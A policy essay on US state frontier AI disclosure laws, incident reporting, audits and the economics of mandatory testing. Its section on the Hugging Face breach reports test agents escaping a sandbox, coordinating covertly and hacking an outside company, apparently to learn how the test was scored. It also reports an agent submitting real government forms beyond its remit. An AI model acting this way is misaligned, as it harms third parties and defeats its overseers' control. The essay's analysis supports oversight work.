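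AI test results are also harder to reuse. Two companies that sell the same molecule can rely on one toxicity study, but a test of one developer's model doesn't show whether another's is safe. The second developer still has to run its own test, though it could use the first developer's control software, tasks and scoring method. If a law required every large developer to run a particular test, they could share the cost, and each could state in its transparency report which version it used. Four developers splitting the cost of a $3 million test environment equally would pay $750,000 each.

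Warnings about flaws are less suitable for sale, because the public benefits when every developer fixes a flaw, and a fee would give the poorest companies a reason to go without the warning. The pesticide law offers a useful precedent, since the EPA doesn't delay a registration while the companies argue about money. An AI scheme could send out warnings immediately and free of charge, and leave the companies to negotiate payment for test environments and filters that save them substantial work. An arbitrator would still need to see what these had cost to build, or large developers could use inflated bills to keep newcomers out.

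### Property and speech under the Constitution

In the *Monsanto* case, pesticide makers received permission to sell a closely regulated product in exchange for their later studies. The Massachusetts law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) offered tobacco companies no such bargain. It required them to report each brand's added ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. According to the lead opinion, publication would destroy the value of the recipes, and the state had shown little evidence that it would make anyone healthier. The opinion also declined to treat the right to keep selling a lawful product as a benefit like the one Monsanto had received.

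AI developers don't need a licence to sell their models either, so a state that forced them to publish a secret filter or training method could lose in the same way. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. Confidential reports to a state office also carry less risk, because a secret keeps its value as long as officials protect it. But none of the three states with a frontier AI law is in the First Circuit, so their courts could decide differently.

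Companies also object that disclosure laws make them speak against their will. Perault and Bommasani et al. agree that, under the usual First Amendment test, a state can generally require a company to disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if the duty is not too burdensome. They disagree about how much safety information meets this test. Perault argues that many proposals would fail it because they make developers speculate about future harms.

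Perault relies partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to its Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about such posts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that these reports probably violated the First Amendment. They would have made companies express views on contested political questions, so the court refused to treat them as ordinary commercial speech and applied a much stricter test. Perault writes that the court blocked the law, but the ruling covered only the reports on contested categories, and the court told the trial judge to decide whether the other provisions could stand without them.

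Perault also cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the same court objected to making online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The businesses would have given those assessments only to the government. A state therefore can't assume that keeping reports confidential protects a reporting law from a free-speech challenge, even though it helps protect trade secrets.

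Under these rulings, test results should be the easiest safety disclosures to defend. How often a model completed an attack, such as in 12 of 50 attempts, is a fact about a product, and so is the date of an incident. An assessment of catastrophic risk requires more judgment, and a developer could argue that experts disagree about such risks. But a court could reasonably treat that assessment differently from X Corp.'s disclosures, because the developer would be judging its own product, while X Corp. had to take a position on what other people say online.

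xAI's challenge to California's training-data law will test some of this reasoning. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), including where the data came from and who owns it. xAI claims that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

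According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the judge accepted that datasets could in principle qualify as trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general because the company hadn't shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. This suggests that a developer can comply without giving away much, though it could also mean that the summaries tell the public very little. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) defend the law by comparing the summary to an ingredient label. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't entirely help their argument, since the tobacco companies won their case over ingredient lists.

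xAI appealed, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief on the other side, which urges the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

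The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, so a win for xAI wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI has two trade-secret arguments that would be weaker against SB 53. AB 2013 has no redaction clause like SB 53's. It also applies to systems that companies released before the legislature passed it, and under *Monsanto*, a company has a stronger claim if it could not have known the terms in advance.

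The free-speech ruling could matter more for safety disclosures. If the Ninth Circuit treats even a summary of datasets as more than ordinary commercial speech, developers could use the same reasoning against a duty to publish test results. If it accepts the summary as factual information about a product, California will find it easier to defend requirements to report tests and incidents, although developers could still challenge the duty to assess catastrophic risk.

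## The case that present disclosure duties are too weak

Some critics think SB 53 requires too little disclosure to put competitors in the same position. Suppose two developers find that their models could carry out a large cyberattack unaided, so both must summarise the results in their transparency reports. One writes that its model succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts and explains which safeguards failed. The other writes only that it has assessed the risk of cyberattacks and considers it acceptable. Both could plausibly claim to have complied, but the first report gives a journalist much more to quote. A mandate removes the competitive disadvantage of disclosure only for information that every company has to publish, so a company that adds detail can still lose business to one that does the minimum.

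### A framework can promise very little

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out the main objections in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). A large developer decides what its safety framework promises, so it could say in effect that it considers catastrophic risks unimportant and does almost nothing about them. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, much as xAI weakened its promise in 2025 to notify law enforcement. SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovered in a model already in use.

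SB 53 also makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model before release, while its rival promises to consider outside testing. If neither arranges any, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Lawyers who want to avoid fines therefore have a reason to recommend vaguer wording. If the law set minimum safeguards, every large developer would have to promise them, and lawyers would no longer have this reason to keep those promises vague.

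Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a similar objection to the rules on risk assessments. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments, but it doesn't define what makes one adequate, prescribe any test, or stop a company from releasing a model that fails. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release of models that failed defined safety tests.

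The essay also scores SB 53 on four principles from a checklist of 37. The law gets 2 out of 5 each for governance, safety and accountability, and 1 for its treatment of data, an average of 1.75. These scores add little to the argument. The lowest one reflects the lack of rules on training data, which California covers separately in AB 2013. The objection about adequate testing is stronger, because a company can satisfy the law with an easy test that its model was sure to pass.

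ARI preferred the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The 2026 amendment removed that ban, so ARI can no longer cite New York as an example.

### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym and involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests for the test and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

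The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks one action at a time. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. As far as outsiders could tell, nobody had instructed them to do this.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and on July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI worked out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It announced its role the next day.

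OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that the agents broke in to get the test answers, but METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

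The public waited five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement for an account of how many agents took part and why. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations into such incidents as voluntary and limited. It says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, argues that the breach was part of a pattern. On November 16 he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, alleging that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).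 That figure counts losses of control, not successful cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Why the breach fell outside the state laws

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
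- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The breach looks most like a loss of control, but that category requires someone to be hurt, and nobody was. It also caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe. Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, but it has three other conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach clearly met all of them.

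| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means; in July, outsiders did not know whether they had hidden their actions |
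| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | The test measured hacking in a closed environment, not attacks on real companies | It was still a test of offensive hacking |
| The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Autonomous hacking makes an agent more dangerous | So do most improvements in AI models; the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries |

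METR's later findings strengthen the case on deception only somewhat. The unauthorised message board shows that the agents got around a control meant to keep them apart, which is different from misleading the people who built the control.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, but one can reasonably argue that this attack met it. The state laws list unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents did both, and OpenAI took a week to realise it. That could demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe even though the attack did little damage.

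California's officials did not accept that argument. They said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Pho also reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI. The European Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, so reporting doesn't depend on proving deception. But GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

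Under the deception category, developers and officials also have to settle difficult facts before anyone has to file a report. It may take an investigation to establish whether an agent hid its actions or whether an escape reveals a greater danger. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty should bring out this information, so it shouldn't depend on someone already having it. A company with a plausible doubt about any one condition has a reason to stay silent, and the state may never learn enough to challenge that decision.

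Shorter deadlines would not have helped much in this case. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents were connected with the attack, and it went public the next day. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days, until August 4. The 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws would have ended on July 23, unless OpenAI had earlier grounds for suspicion. The longer delay came before that discovery.

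### Reporting events before they cause serious harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. The Hugging Face breach was more than a near miss, because it imposed costs on a company uninvolved in the test. The state laws exclude near misses, except for some cases of deception, and they also exclude much actual harm. An agent that escaped and did $900 million in damage without injuring anyone would fall outside every reporting category except perhaps deception.

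In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an event much closer to a pure near miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model couldn't load the practice version of a US government form it was supposed to fill out, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. But the same behavior might do much more damage if the form moved money or changed a medical record.

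GovAI makes seven recommendations for catching such events and learning from them. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, they would probably have had these effects:

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | OpenAI would have had to report the escape even if the agents had harmed nobody |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The duty would clearly have covered an unreleased model in an internal test |
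| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Outside investigators would not have needed OpenAI's consent |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face or officials might have identified OpenAI's agents sooner |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could have counted on a record of what the agents did |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have risked less by reporting |
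| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Officials could have checked the repairs, and other developers would have learned from the failure |

Better attribution most directly addresses the week OpenAI lost. A mark that let a victim trace an agent to its developer could have helped Hugging Face contact OpenAI during the attack. The investigation rule matters more for the weeks after the attack, because California's incident form collects little more than a date and a short description.

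Arnold and Llerena also want companies to disclose more about the models they use internally. Developers often have better models than the public does, and may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. The state already receives summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public may hear nothing about an unreleased model for months. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports on unreleased models, which would also give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a launch.

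Lawmakers still have to decide which events count. They could require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model, even if no one is hurt. That rule would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the visa applications, but not the earlier example of a developer finding that its model can help someone break into a water company, because that model did what its user asked.

Arnold and Llerena agree that a loss of control should trigger a report, but they think it should not be the only trigger, because companies can argue over what the term means. They would also require companies to report information likely to change how officials or the public understand a risk, including unexpected events, evidence of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The water-company finding would probably qualify. The drawback is that companies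 would have to guess what officials would find surprising.

For that reason, Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have limited power to write detailed rules and revise them as officials learn more. SB 53 gives no agency this power over its main definitions. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. ARI considers this a tolerable weakness in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It would be more serious in a federal law, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when its members agree.

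### What has changed since the breach

OpenAI itself asked California for a stricter law on August 22, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring by then, so the change would have made its rivals take on an expense it already had. The proposed wording is also fairly narrow, and might not cover the visa applications, since the model apparently used a public form without bypassing any security.

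In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It proposes binding minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, which would answer ARI's main objection. It would also require companies to report losses of control that hurt nobody, and cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

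None of this was law in early December, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (2026) by Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, he writes, but the legislature could act sooner by passing an urgency measure with a two-thirds majority or by using a special session called by the governor.

The federal government has also acted, though mostly without legislation. After Anthropic's visa disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for this, as Hoefer recounts. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes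 Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Checking whether disclosures are true

More detailed reports are useful only if they are accurate. ARI complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to check their accuracy, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about the same problem in their report for Newsom, which based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". ARI quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary, but California enacted the transparency recommendations first.

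Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. According to the National Law Review, auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and must assess a developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the law. Such an audit could catch a company that falsely claims to have run tests. It would reveal less about a company that promised very little, because an auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with its framework. Audits therefore work better alongside minimum standards. If a law required developers to monitor agents during dangerous tests, an auditor could check whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect an escape within hours.

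In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These laws should help a developer find a qualified auditor, but the requirement that every large developer submit to one appears only in the November recommendations.

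Auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they assess usually hire them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has called this a potential conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

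Under the November recommendations, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors could report bad news without worrying about losing a client. The state would see the auditors' findings without redactions. But Wiblin says there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. If the state required audits too quickly, they could be superficial.

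### The case for gathering evidence first

Defenders of SB 53 reply that a disclosure law must come before stricter rules because it supplies the evidence for them. Singer and Phillips-Robins called the law's approach "evidence-generating" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues develop the argument in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

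On one view, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own protections, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose what they did. Governments can then use that evidence to check companies' claims and write better rules.

This is a good argument against fixing detailed technical standards too soon. A law written in 2024 might have required a particular test that later models could pass while remaining dangerous. It might also have focused on released models and missed the risks of internal tests. If companies try different safeguards and describe the results, lawmakers can see which ones work before requiring them.

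SB 53 has had less than a year to work, and its first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. That is a weak argument for keeping its present definition of an incident, because the law's reporting channel can't supply evidence about events that companies don't have to report. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of evidence lawmakers needed, yet California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached.

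Singer and colleagues partly accept this. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their concession carries some weight because several of them have ties to the approach they defend. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

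ARI and the Carnegie writers therefore disagree less about reporting than about when to set minimum standards. A state could widen incident reporting now and use the results to decide which safeguards to require. It could also require a few basic protections now, such as monitoring agents during hacking tests, because the July breach already provides evidence for them.

### What a wider duty would cost

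A stricter mandate would make more information available to all competitors, which would reduce the competitive penalty for disclosing it. But it would also increase the costs that remain even when everyone discloses. In the earlier example with two developers, both gained from a mandate only if what they learned from each other was worth more than the cost of disclosing. Near-miss reports could increase both the value of what developers learn and the cost of disclosing, but nobody has measured either.

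OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control roughly indicates the possible workload. If a short notice takes two working days and a full investigation takes 100, fully investigating 80 events would take 8,000 days, or about 36 people working for a year. Sending short notices for all 80 and then fully investigating the five most serious would take 660 days, or about three people working for a year. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar division, with brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a narrower range. They would also let a company send a simple notice first if writing a full report would distract staff from stopping the incident.

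Legal exposure is harder to limit. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own count of incidents, and a rule requiring every laboratory to produce such a count would give regulators similar material about all of them. A small developer might struggle to afford even one lawsuit.

But common reporting could leave a company less exposed, because it would no longer be the only one with a published number. Nobody outside the industry can tell whether 80 losses of control is unusually high for a company that runs as many tests as OpenAI. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had to count the same events in the same way, and report how much testing they did, officials could compare the companies' rates and more easily judge OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out.

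## Whether a duty to report discourages companies from looking for danger

A developer that has to publish how often it loses control of its models can lower the number by making the models safer or by running fewer dangerous tests. In the earlier example, the developer paid specialists to test whether its model could help someone break into a water company's control software, and learned that it could. If it had skipped the test, it would not have known about the danger and would have had nothing to report.

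A duty to report only known dangers could bring back part of the competitive penalty that a common duty is meant to remove, because it can put the companies that look hardest for danger at a disadvantage. A rival that has found the same danger in its own model must report it too, but one that never ran the test can lawfully say nothing and may win the customers who leave the developer that reported it.

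The problem extends to monitoring. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the 15 days may never begin for a developer that barely monitors its agents. Such a developer can also more easily defend a reassuring statement about catastrophic risk, since it has no test result that contradicts the statement.

### When ignorance pays

Suppose a test costs a company 1, in arbitrary units, and finds a serious flaw one time in five. Fixing the flaw saves the company 20, perhaps by preventing an attack that would have led to lawsuits. Without a duty to report, testing gains the company an average of 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3, so the company tests and repairs what it finds without disclosing it.

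Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, testing a model costs the company 1, and finding and fixing a flaw is worth 20 to it. Suppose also that a law requires the company to report every serious flaw, including those it has fixed, and each report costs it 30 in lost sales and legal exposure. Testing is then worth 0.2 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −3, so the company stops testing. It files no reports, and the one model in five that has a flaw goes on sale without the repair.

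Several changes would make the company test again:

| Rule or circumstance | Value of testing to the company |
|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 |
| Duty to report | 0.2 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −3 |
| Duty to report, with a safe harbour that cuts the loss from 30 to 10 | 0.2 × (20 − 10) − 1 = 1 |
| Duty to report, where a clean result brings in business worth 4 | 0.2 × (20 − 30) + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 |
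| Duty to report, where fixing a flaw saves 36 because courts award larger damages | 0.2 × (36 − 30) − 1 = 0.2 |
| Duty to report and duty to test | −3, which beats paying an expected fine above 3 |

A safe harbour is a legal promise to waive or reduce a company's punishment for what it reports in good faith. In this example, testing pays for itself only if the safe harbour brings the cost of a report below 15.

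Lawmakers could also exempt flaws that the company has already fixed, which would restore the full value of 3. But other developers whose models had the same flaw would then get no warning.

### What the economic models prove

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Matthews and Postlewaite reached a result they called paradoxical: a seller will test its product and disclose what it learns unless disclosure is mandatory. Testing costs nothing in their model, according to Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010).

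The explanation is closely related to unraveling. Without a mandate, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, and the seller can't prove that it never tested, so it does better to test and publish. With a mandate that sellers obey, silence can only mean that the seller hasn't tested, so buyers have less reason to distrust a silent seller.

Polinsky and Shavell considered tests that cost money. In their model, each company sells a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product will cause. It can pay to find out, and testing costs some companies more than others. Customers know the range of possible harms but can't see which companies have tested. A company that learns how much harm its product will cause can prove it to customers.

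Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer an expected $8 of harm. It costs nothing to make, and ten thousand buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10, before subtracting the harm they expect. If buyers know the product is harmless, the company does best by charging $5 and earns $25,000. If buyers know it is harmful, the best price is $1 and the profit is $1,000.

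Without a mandate, companies that find harm keep quiet. If half of all companies test, the silent ones are the half that never tested and the quarter of all companies that tested and found harm. Buyers therefore expect $5.33 of harm from any silent company, which then earns about $5,400.

| | Disclosure is mandatory | Disclosure is voluntary and half the companies test |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a test finds no harm | $25,000 | $25,000 |
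| Profit after a test finds harm | $1,000 | $5,400 |
| Profit without a test | $9,000 | $5,400 |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | $4,000 | $9,800 |

A company whose test costs $6,000 would run it only if it could hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a mandate always makes testing worth less, for the two reasons in the table. It stops a company that tests from hiding a bad result, and it frees a company that doesn't test from the suspicion that it is hiding one.

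But they also prove that testing keeps some value under a mandate, because a company that knows how harmful its product is can set a better price. Companies with cheap tests continue to run them. In the earlier calculation, the company stops testing altogether because a clean result wins it no business.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate lets buyers avoid products that companies know to be harmful, and stops buyers from distrusting companies that haven't tested. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, so buyers hear more good news. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that a legislator could use to determine which effect is larger.

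Liability for harm can change the result. If companies must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not they were careless, customers no longer care how risky a product is. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same amount of testing. Under a negligence rule, companies take enough care to avoid liability, so the original result still holds.

A company in the model can't use what it learns to fix its product, whereas AI developers often test for that purpose. Being able to make repairs gives developers a reason to test under either rule, but it also means that the public loses more when a developer stops testing.

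In the model, one company's result also gives customers no information about another's product. AI models often share flaws, so a bad report about one might make customers warier of all of them, and the reporting company would lose less business to its rivals. On the other hand, the harm in the model falls on buyers, while in the water-company example it falls on outsiders, and buyers may pay little extra for an AI model that is safe for other people.

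Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a company has information. They think this is reasonable because the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. They write that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the state could also fully control how much companies test.

### How the concern applies to AI

The usual example of this problem is a drug company that must disclose everything its studies find. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* points out that such a company might run fewer studies of side effects. Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument about AI. If a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law doesn't say what an assessment must include, the company gains by skipping the assessment or making it less rigorous.

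The American state laws partly fit this description. A large developer can't safely drop a test it has promised in its safety framework, but it can promise fewer tests or easier ones.

Arnold and Llerena base their argument on incentives and don't name a developer that has tested less because of a reporting law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there has been little time for such a change to appear. OpenAI was still running demanding hacking tests that July, and they led to an attack on Hugging Face. The continued testing is weak evidence against the concern, because California's officials decided that even the attack wasn't reportable. A broader duty would give companies more reason to avoid such tests.

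Developers do sometimes invite outsiders to look for flaws. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. The developers evidently thought learning about the flaws was worth the risk of embarrassment.

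Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose much more about the models they use internally, including how long the models work without human direction and how well the safeguards have performed in tests. They concede that a regulator may object to what a developer discloses, even confidentially. They answer that the developer still benefits from finding a bad practice, because it can fix the practice before it causes a serious incident. In the calculation above, the developer benefits only if the fix saves more than the report costs, by enough to cover the cost of the test.

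### Requiring companies to test

If a law requires both testing and reporting, a company can no longer lawfully stay ignorant of dangers by not testing. In the example, testing leaves the company at −3, so it would rather test than face an expected fine above 3. If the law names the test, officials would notice a missing result, so the fine itself need not be much larger than 3.

Making the company test well is much harder. Suppose it can run a superficial test that costs 0.2 and finds the flaw only one time in fifty. This test is worth 0.02 × (20 − 30) − 0.2 = −0.4, so the company would much rather run it than the thorough one. It can then report a clean result, and the fine for not testing no longer applies.

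Companies may choose easy tests even when nobody forces them to test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, modelled sellers who pick their own test and can hide a failure by claiming to have no usable result. Such a seller wants to pass whenever its product is worth more than buyers would pay a seller that discloses no result. If it uses a pass-or-fail test, it therefore sets the bar at about that level, and buyers learn little from a pass about whether the product is excellent or barely adequate. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could give buyers better information by requiring a harder test.

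A mandate makes it riskier to hide a failure, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to specify the test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. The European Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts don't agree on what it would be.

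A rule that requires specific tests also doesn't make companies look for other dangers. Polinsky and Shavell mention an American rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. If lawmakers made developers measure how well a model writes hacking tools, some might spend less on finding out whether it can trick a water company's staff into revealing a password. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that companies may improve the aspects of quality they must disclose and neglect the rest.

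Outside testers could make superficial testing harder, because they would decide how much effort to put in and choose some of the methods. A law could also require monitoring instead of particular tests, as OpenAI suggested to California in August 2026. Such a rule wouldn't require anyone to predict how a model will misbehave.

### Reporting on a schedule or without names

According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that periodic reports would save time and give developers less reason to rush tests before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how their internal models score on a few standard tests of programming and AI research after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

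A reporting schedule alone doesn't stop a company from staying ignorant, because a company that has run no tests can file an empty report on time. Requiring companies to answer fixed questions helps more. For instance, Charnock and colleagues would ask whether a developer has tried to make its model fool the systems that monitor it. A developer that hasn't tried would have to admit this, so readers could distinguish an untested model from one that was tested and found safe.

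Charnock and colleagues note that the more complex tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, but they don't expect frequent testing to be too great a burden, since developers already run these tests for major releases. The scores may also become less informative as the best models approach the maximum. A developer that finds a danger the day after filing could wait almost three months to mention it, so scheduled reports can't replace urgent incident reports.

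Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding a problem. This mainly protects sales. If lost customers account for 20 of the 30 that a report costs, perfect anonymity would cut the cost to 10 and make testing worthwhile again.

But few companies train models of this kind, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the one involved. A vaguer account would protect the company better but teach its rivals less. Officials also can't investigate a company or check its repairs without knowing its name. Telling officials the name but withholding it from the public would solve that problem, though it would leave the company exposed to prosecution.

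### Safe harbours and the aviation model

A safe harbour removes the legal part of the cost of a report. If lawsuits and fines account for 20 of the 30, the report then costs 10, and testing is worth 1. If they account for only 10, the report still costs 20 in lost sales, and testing is worth 0.2 × (20 − 20) − 1 = −1. In that case, the law would also have to keep the report from customers to make testing worthwhile.

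If a safe harbour does cut the cost to 10, it also discourages superficial testing. The thorough test is then worth 1 and the superficial one 0.02 × (20 − 10) − 0.2 = 0, so the company prefers the thorough test. A fine for not testing can't achieve this, because the company avoids the fine with either test. This is a good reason to combine the two remedies.

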